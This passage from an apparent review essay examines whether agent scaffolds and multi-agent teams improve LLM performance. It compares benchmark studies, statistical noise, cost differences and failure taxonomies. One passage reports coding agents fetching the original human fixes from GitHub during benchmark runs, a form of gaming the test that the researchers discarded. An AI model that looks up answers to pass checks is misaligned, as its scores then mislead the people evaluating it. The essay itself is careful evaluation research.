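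Models often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, such as very long texts. If a system can divide an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces, no single call has to handle anything unfamiliar. This works only if dividing the task is also familiar to the model. Zhang, Li and Khattab think it usually is, because a model can often outline an approach to a problem without knowing the solution. They expect that training models to divide tasks and delegate the parts will be more efficient than continuing to scale up single models.

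OOLONG-Pairs fits this hypothesis well. GPT-5 could write loops and GPT-5-mini could label questions, but a single call could not combine these skills over hundreds of lines. The hypothesis also explains why the same model can look incapable in one set-up and competent in another.

The main difficulty is that managing a scaffold well is itself a capability, and models often lack it. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder labelled the questions through sub-calls and built a complete list of pairs in a variable. The scaffold had made success possible, but the model then repeated the work several times, ignored the stored list and wrote out a wrong answer.

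Zhang, Li and Khattab accept that models need training to divide tasks correctly. In a recursive scaffold, a model with 4 billion parameters solved almost none of a set of million-token problems. After training on much shorter and easier problems, it solved all of them. They take this as evidence that the model nearly had the necessary skills before training. It is also evidence that the original weights were not enough, even with the right scaffold.

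This experiment also lacks a baseline in which a model of the same size is trained without the scaffold. Yang and colleagues come closer, because they trained models both with and without isolated subtasks. On familiar problems, the models without subtasks caught up once they had enough data. On longer problems, the models with subtasks did better. This supports the idea that dividing work helps with unfamiliar tasks, at least in models trained to divide it.

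It is also unclear whether better models will need less help from a scaffold. Kimi K2 did better alone in Wang's test, but Lumelsky's version of the scaffold raised GPT-5.2's score by about 30 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by only 3. A stronger model may need less help with a given text but also write better programs when a scaffold lets it.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because people can blame any failure on a bad scaffold. A fair test would need to limit what the scaffold may contain. If it may include advice based on earlier failures at the same task, as in the LongCoT exercise, success is weaker evidence of what the model could already do. A stricter test would give the model a general set of tools and an unfamiliar kind of problem, and leave it to decide how to divide the work.

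## Experiments: different scaffolds around the same model

Studies disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, by up to 28 percentage points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about as many hard programming tasks as rerunning the same scaffold did. Many of these experiments include a scaffold that is little more than a loop, so they also test whether elaborate parts add anything beyond basic tool access.

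### Studies that found large differences

Starace published the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each of five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in every scaffold. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that ended because of a software fault. The last column compares the two scaffolds that had the same tools.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Three roles minus plan-then-execute (95% interval) |
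|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | +26 points (17 to 36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | +4 (−4 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | +1 (−4 to 7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | −11 (−19 to −4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | −4 (−9 to 1) |

The largest gap, 28 points with an interval of 21 to 36, was for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models. This is contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

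The software fault makes the size of that gap uncertain. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. This ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the three-role scaffold and none of its runs in ReAct. If those 43 runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points (7 to 22). The fault occurred after the software had trimmed old tool results from a run's history, so it probably affected long runs on difficult questions. Excluding those runs may therefore overstate the three-role scaffold's performance.

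The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did equally well in both scaffolds with search, so its 28 points may come mostly from the tools. For Haiku and Gemini, the structure itself seems to matter. Haiku did much better with a rater that could send work back, while Gemini did better with a plan and no rater.

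Benchmark studies have reported gaps of a similar size. According to Liu and Han, *Harness-Bench* (2026) found a spread of 23.8 points among six scaffolds run on the same pool of models, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found 27.4 points among five scaffolds on one model. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests for the fix, Guo and colleagues list published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its vendor's scaffold, though these scores do not come from a controlled experiment.

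*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one as part of a project with 21,730 agent runs. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. If the two scaffolds were equally good and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the specialised one would win at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time, and at least 9 about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this because the twelve comparisons on each benchmark use the same tasks, so they aren't independent.

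A specialised scaffold also contains people's knowledge of the task. The prompts in the CORE-Bench scaffold, for example, direct the model towards reproducing research, so the scaffold's advantage is weak evidence about whether layers of model calls help. Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between two agents whose accuracy on a web-navigation benchmark differed by two points, but those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds.

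### Studies that found small differences

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran all seven on the 45 hardest tasks, which take people at least an hour, and four of them on 447 others. They also ran every model again in at least one scaffold with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each of the three scaffolds had the highest score with two models, and two tied for the highest score with the seventh. On the larger set, Claude Code and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The intervals were wider for individual models. For eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds, the 90% interval was within 5 points of zero.

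The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

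Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common assumption that a vendor's own scaffold gets the most out of its model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in their vendor's scaffold and in a neutral one, deepagents. The tasks came from a company's private code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has a larger comparison, on 642 programming tasks, that includes Pi, the deliberately small agent.

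| Study | Scaffolds compared | Model | Difference in success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Anthropic's minus deepagents | Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.25 points (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Arjmandi | OpenAI's minus deepagents | GPT-5.5 | +1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) |
| Vats and Golev | Goose minus OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | −2 (−12 to 8) |
| Vats and Golev | Goose minus OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | −8 (−18 to 0) |
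| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | −0.8 (−2.6 to 1.0) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode | Kimi K3 | −0.2 (−1.4 to 1.1) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Pi minus OpenCode | Inkling | −7.5 (−10.2 to −4.7) |

The first four intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement. Only the larger study rules out differences of more than about 3 points, and it does so for two models. It finds a clear difference for a third.

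An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In Arjmandi's experiment with Opus, Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from company code but led by 23.7 points on 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so another experiment would have to confirm it. The 80 tasks also came from a pool of 256 and included every task on which the two vendors' agents had disagreed in an earlier run, which probably makes differences easier to find than in a random sample.

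*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no sign that longer projects favour elaborate scaffolds. It gave agents chains of requests to carry out one after another in the same codebase. None of the three alternative scaffolds completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent with any of four models. In the twelve comparisons, the differences ranged from 0 to −29 points, and five were clearly negative. GLM-5.3-Flash did worse with all three alternatives, and it broke existing functions more often when it had more tools.

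METR compared time horizons instead of success rates. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. METR wanted to know whether its own general scaffolds performed worse than commercial coding products, which would lead it to underestimate models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, then randomly resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

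Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR probably compared each product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model. However, both products are designed for a user to check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help when there was no user to reply. METR also used ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, which METR thinks might do better.

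### Costs differ more than scores

In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending did not detectably improve results. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at the hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, at about three times the cost per solved task.

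Much of the difference comes from text that the scaffold sends with every call. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short prompt, taking 141 steps per task compared with Claude Code's 104. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. Token use nearly doubled over those releases, but a fixed model's score did not improve significantly.

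Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's reported count was about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and it solved 48% of the tasks, so it used roughly 13,500 tokens per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, so that is about 750 tokens per turn, fewer than mini-SWE-agent needs for its instructions alone. A scaffold that sends the growing history with every call could hardly use so few, so Goose's counter may have omitted most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

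Some providers include cached tokens in the input count, and others list them separately. Arjmandi's software at first treated all providers the same way and overstated some costs by a factor of five to eight. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's, and perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's.

### Why the results disagree

**Adapters.** An adapter is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark by passing in the task and collecting the answer. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. This 54-point difference is twice the spread among the scaffolds. The low score results from a bad connection that users would not encounter in normal use. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers from the products because of stray spaces or line breaks, and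 rescored those runs. OpenCode's search tools download a program when first used, so they would have failed in Liu and Han's offline tests if the program had not been installed in advance. A scaffold with an undetected fault of this kind is likely to come last in a study of many scaffolds, and so determine the size of the reported spread.

**Noise.** An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified whose scores spread by up to 6 points. For comparison, Zhipu AI advertises a gain of 2.4 points for its own scaffold over Claude Code. If two runs disagree on a share r of n tasks, the smallest true difference that a standard test will detect four times in five is approximately

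2.8 × √(r/n).

With r = 0.14 and 445 tasks, this is about 5 points. The approximation fails for small task sets. An exact calculation by Liu and Han shows that a test on 45 tasks would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. A single significant result can also mislead. In a first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have looked like a real effect to anyone who saw only that run.

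Reporting the best score minus the worst adds to the problem, because the result can never be negative. If six scaffolds were equally good and random variation gave each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would still beat the worst by 3.8 points on average. Random variation may explain GPT-5.5's 6-point gap in the GAIA experiment, since no pairwise comparison of its scaffolds was significant. But noise of this size cannot explain spreads of 24 or 27 points.

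**Unequal budgets.** Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands after 40 turns but could limit OpenCode only by time. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and tested whatever code existed at that point. Of 81 runs stopped this way, 22 had already produced a correct fix, so counting every unfinished run as a failure would have changed the scores. METR suspected that 8 million tokens were too few for Opus in Claude Code, so it repeated the test with 32 million and found almost no change.

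**Answers from the web.** In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original human fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. These attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off access. If a comparison allows web access, a scaffold with a better search tool may simply find more published answers. Kapoor and colleagues found a related fault in a customer-service scaffold whose prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

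When tasks are so easy that every agent solves nearly all of them, a better scaffold cannot show much advantage. On the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, it passed between 93% and 95% in each. HarnessTax, a Berkeley study described in Dickson's *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (2026), ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. It also found small differences in success and large ones in cost, but its best combination of model and scaffold solved 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two benchmarks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Easy tasks do not explain every small effect, since most models in Liu and Han's study passed about half the hard tasks or fewer.

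**The kind of task.** Bug fixing needs little more than a shell, which all the main coding scaffolds provide. GAIA requires web research, so the quality of the browser or search tool matters more. The GAIA experiment also ran with the models' extended reasoning turned off, which may have lowered ReAct's scores. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for one Qwen model on the hard coding tasks, it lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 to 3 points in the two larger scaffolds, a gain within the noise. A scaffold that requires a written plan may partly replace reasoning the model would otherwise do.

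Large effects also occur in coding when the simpler scaffold runs into a hard limit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a study in which better management of a very small context window raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the improvement carried over to three other models. Similarly, recursive language models helped most when a text or an answer was too long for one call. The studies are easier to reconcile if scaffolds matter mainly when they supply something the task needs and the alternative lacks, such as room in the context window or a usable search tool. Once the basic scaffold has those things, more elaborate scaffolding seems to add little to success on coding tasks.

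### Whether different scaffolds unlock different problems

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses CORE-Bench to argue that two scaffolds with the same average score can solve different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and the benchmark's own scaffold, but on 12 of the 39 tasks, one succeeded and the other failed. For every task, at least one of the scaffolds tested with Opus succeeded, so picking the right scaffold each time would have given a score of 100%.

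Chance could produce the same pattern. Each scaffold failed 7 of the 39 tasks. If each set of 7 had been picked at random, the scaffolds would have disagreed on 11.5 tasks on average, almost exactly what happened. Unrelated failures might mean that the scaffolds have different weaknesses, or just that Opus fails some tasks unpredictably. Running each scaffold again would show which explanation is right.

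Liu and Han did this for their 45 hard tasks, and the medians were as follows.

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the scaffold altered no more outcomes than a rerun did, though it should have altered more if different scaffolds let the model solve different problems. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun, while changing the model made a detectable difference.

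A more specific test is whether a scaffold wins the same tasks twice. For two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks where only one of two scaffolds succeeded in each of two rounds. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of 12 such cases, about what chance would give. In the equivalent test between the two models, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These samples are too small to rule out that a few tasks do suit one scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, OpenCode led in both rounds, solving 27 tasks each time, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

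The perfect score on CORE-Bench also combines several attempts at each task, which raises the number of tasks solved at least once even when the scaffold stays the same. The score should therefore be compared with repeated runs of one scaffold. Without that comparison, it is weak evidence that scaffolds let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, and Liu and Han's reruns are evidence against that claim for bug fixing.

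### How much the model and the scaffold each explain

Some studies estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed over 25,000 runs on scientific tasks and attributed 41.4% of the explained variation to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold.

These percentages depend heavily on which models and scaffolds a study includes. Ríos-García and colleagues tested models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only two similar scaffolds. With three equally strong models and one badly broken scaffold, the same method would attribute nearly everything to the scaffold.

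Leaderboards also make it difficult to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because developers often submit a model in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found more overlap on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which covers 89 command-line tasks, than on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench, 29 of the 55 models appear in more than one scaffold, and 23 of the 45 scaffolds ran with more than one model.

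The study tested how well other results on Terminal-Bench predict an agent's score. Guessing the overall average for every agent gave an error of 18.4 points. Using the same model's average score in other runs cut the error to 4.9 points, and a statistical model that also accounted for the scaffold cut it only to 4.1. Someone choosing among the agents on that leaderboard therefore mainly needs to know which model each one uses. The leaderboard contains only scaffolds that people have built and submitted, so these results don't rule out a much better one.

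Scores can vary widely even when the model and scaffold stay the same. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that differences between configurations, which included the model, its budget and the information it received, accounted for 46.1% of the variation in scores. The other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

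Customers want to know which product works better as sold, so a comparison for them should keep each product's tools, prompts and default limits. Testing whether the organisation of the calls adds a capability would require giving every scaffold the same tools and varying only the structure. Starace's comparison of the two scaffolds with search is a test of this second kind, although the faulty runs affect it.

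The model must stay the same throughout, including its reasoning setting and maximum reply length. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, so Arjmandi's software checked the model's identity before each phase of testing. The network rules should also be identical, and the tasks should be private or recent enough that neither the web nor the training data contains the answers. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't be used to measure the difference between scaffolds.

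Budgets need to match in tokens or money as well as time, and testing at several budget levels would show whether an apparent advantage comes from a larger budget. A plain loop that uses fewer tokens should get extra attempts to make up the difference. Liu and Han rescored some finished runs under equal token limits, but an agent that knows its limit in advance might work differently. Before the main experiment, someone should read failed runs from every scaffold to check that the adapter works.

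The experiment would also have to be large. Detecting a 2-point difference with one run per scaffold takes about 2,700 tasks by the formula above, six times as many as Liu and Han's larger set. Repeated runs reduce that number by averaging out some of the noise, and show how much two scaffolds would differ by chance. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several models, since OpenCode was clearly behind with one of Liu and Han's models and ahead with another. Their study comes closest to this design for coding, with reruns, seven models and no internet access. However, it compared products as shipped, so the tools differed, and it did not give the cheaper scaffolds extra attempts with the money saved.

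## Experiments: several agents against one at equal compute

An orchestrator with sub-agents could do better than one agent because the sub-agents can search in parallel, and each starts with a fresh context. One agent can also check another's work without having absorbed its mistakes. But if the total budget stays the same, each agent gets only a share of it and must use some of that share for messages. Short messages can also leave out something important, as in the gift-card example.

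### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison of these designs. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools and prompts. The single agent was a plain loop. The standard teams had three working agents, organised in one of four ways:

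- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with each other directly for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

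The table shows the single agent's average success rate, and how much the best and worst teams raised or lowered it in relative terms.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
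| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Bug fixing | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The centralised team gained 28 percentage points on financial analysis, and the independent team lost 40 percentage points on crafting. The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%.

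The financial questions are easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies its operations. Crafting steps have to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite on the grid and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

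The compute was less equal than the design intended. Kim and colleagues limited the number of steps and described the reasoning tokens as matched, at about 4,800 per attempt. But the teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

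The teams had more resources than the single agent, which makes their losses more convincing but their gain on financial analysis harder to interpret. Independent teams, whose agents did not coordinate, achieved about 20 of the 28 points there. Experts' marking schemes determined the scores, so an answer that joined three reports may simply have covered more of the listed items.

### The 45% threshold

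Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room to improve and the overhead of coordination is just as large. Their detailed results for bug fixing and command-line tasks fit this well. In all nine cases where a model working alone scored below 45%, at least one of the four teams beat it. Across the nine cases at or above 45%, only one team beat the single agent, using GPT-5 on bug fixing.

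Chance could produce some of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points, and the single agent is compared with the best of four teams. A single agent that was unlucky will tend both to score low and to lose to the best team, and the reverse holds for a lucky one.

The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In this formula, the benefit of more agents falls as the single agent's score rises. That effect is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The paper calls saturation its most robust finding because another term survives this correction, but that term shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. Office tasks are also an exception to the threshold, since decentralised teams improved on a single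 agent that already scored 62.9%. I would treat 45% as a rough rule for these benchmarks.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Hybrid teams amplify them 5.1 times and decentralised teams 7.8 times. These figures can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already fails on more than half the tasks.

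Kim and colleagues define two measures of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The larger figures are for trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work errors cause as they spread. Each design has a single trace-level value, which the analysis applies to every benchmark.

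The ranking is plausible, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. But the independent design is an unusually weak baseline, because its final step can't take a vote. The trace-level measure also did not significantly predict success by itself once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

### What the formula can predict

Kim and colleagues tested the regression by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the results and predicting the rest. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The typical error was therefore √(1 − 0.373), or 79%, of the error from guessing the average. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination improved the predictions very little.

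The formula was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations. However, these came from the same six benchmarks, so the formula had been fitted to other models' results on the same tasks. In a test on web research with three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best for each model. The formula may help someone choose a design for a familiar kind of task, but it can't reliably forecast success on a new one.

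### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple: anyone who has C could write M themselves and then do whatever the recipient of M would have done.

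The experiments used questions that require several linked facts, and tested four models with the same limit on reasoning tokens for every design. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question and each agent passes its result to the next. The results are average accuracies.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
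| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The multi-agent teams outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Much of that lead came from Google's Gemini models, whose token limits are only approximate. At 10,000 tokens, debate nearly matched the single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern in eight studies that compared teams with repeated sampling or a matched-budget baseline. The teams' average was lower in all eight studies, and 4.2 points lower across all the comparisons. But most of the studies in that audit were sceptical of multi-agent systems, so the results don't show how often teams help in general.

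The theorem compares what an ideal reader could conclude from C and from M, but real models don't use everything in a long context. It also doesn't account for the work needed to reach a conclusion. A message listing the prime factors of a large number adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the number already determines them, but it could save the recipient an enormous amount of computation. Nor does the theorem cover sub-agents that open web pages the single agent never opened, because their reports contain information that was not in C.

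Tran and Kiela tested the first of these limits by corrupting the context. The single agent still did better when 30% of the context's tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

Giving agents different information helps only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, while the evidence for the right one was split among them. One call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents debated for about 23,600 tokens and were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. This was a small model, and stronger ones might share more.

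### When a fresh context is worth the handover

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to reconcile the two sides by measuring what a long context costs and what a handover costs. Suppose each extra token of context raises a step's chance of failure by λ, and each step adds k tokens. A handover note has s tokens, and the handover itself ruins the task with probability h. If these probabilities are small and every step gets a new agent, the team wins once the number of steps exceeds

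2(h + λs) / (λk).

The total risk from handovers grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the single agent's extra risk grows roughly with its square. If, for illustration, λ is 0.000005, k is 400, s is 300 and h is 0.02, the formula gives 21.5, so the team does better from 22 steps onwards. If λ is zero, the team never does better, which is the sceptics' result. Passing on the complete state, as the Tower of Hanoi system did, makes h almost zero.

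They tested the idea on a ledger whose later entries sometimes cancel earlier ones. Using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, they measured how quickly a single agent deteriorated and how much was lost in a handover. They then predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. It did so at 20, 50 and 100, with a success rate within 9 points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at 10 remains untested.

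Other remedies may take less compute than a second agent. In a separate test of the same model, padding the context to 63,000 tokens barely affected its arithmetic, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5% because the instruction was so far back. Repeating the instruction beside the question might fix that. A single agent can also get a fresh context through compaction, although it then loses a similar amount of detail.

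The strongest result for teams at similar cost comes from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), which Anchan and Sen summarise. The task hid investors' transactions in long tables of prices. Experts designed a system with separate agents for each investor and ordinary code to direct them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with a vote over repeated attempts and 96.5 with the experts' system, which cost about 16% more. Six automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. Much of GPT-5's gain was due to the people who divided the task, but the agents still had to be good enough at their parts, since the same system raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

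Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, isolated the effect of short messages by comparing a team with a single agent that had the same plan and step limit but kept the full history. In a simulated household task, one team member had to find an object and another had to use it, so the message needed little more than a location. The team led by 19.4 points with the weak Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.3 with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On a trip-planning task with constraints that affected every stage, the team led by 16.1 points with GPT-4o-mini and trailed by 23.3 with Qwen3.5-27B.

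Stronger models seem to gain less from a short context and lose more when a message omits something. Following the team's plan also handicapped the single agent. When it made its own plan, a single Qwen3.5-27B agent scored 90.3% on the household tasks, slightly above the team's 89.5%.

### Teams that use many more tokens

Developers have reported large gains without holding compute equal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents directed by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

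Anthropic also reports that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic attributes most of the success of such teams to the larger number of tokens they can put into a task.

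That can still be an advantage, because a single agent may be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens when its context window is nearly full. Anthropic's report does not include the equal-compute baseline that would test this.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as lost messages or conflicting aims; and inadequate checking of results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". Better organisation may not be enough either. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Cemri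 and colleagues tried clearer roles and different orchestration in an earlier version of the work, and neither solved the problem.

A taxonomy of team failures can't show that a single agent would have succeeded. Vague instructions and weak checks also cause single agents to fail, and only the taxonomy's second group of failures is specific to teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes familiar failures that become more or less common when agents interact from failures that exist only because they interact.

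Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams omitted relevant context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, can't happen to a single agent. They occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

Early versions of Anthropic's research system started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When sub-agents received a vague brief about the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each sub-agent a goal, an output format and clear boundaries. It also added rules about team size to the prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and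 more than ten only for complex research.

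## Trends and training studies: whether models absorb the gain

If a scaffold makes up for something a model does badly, its advantage should shrink when a better model comes out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked that advantage on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, plots two lines over time, one for the best model in a simple ReAct loop and one for the best model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then.

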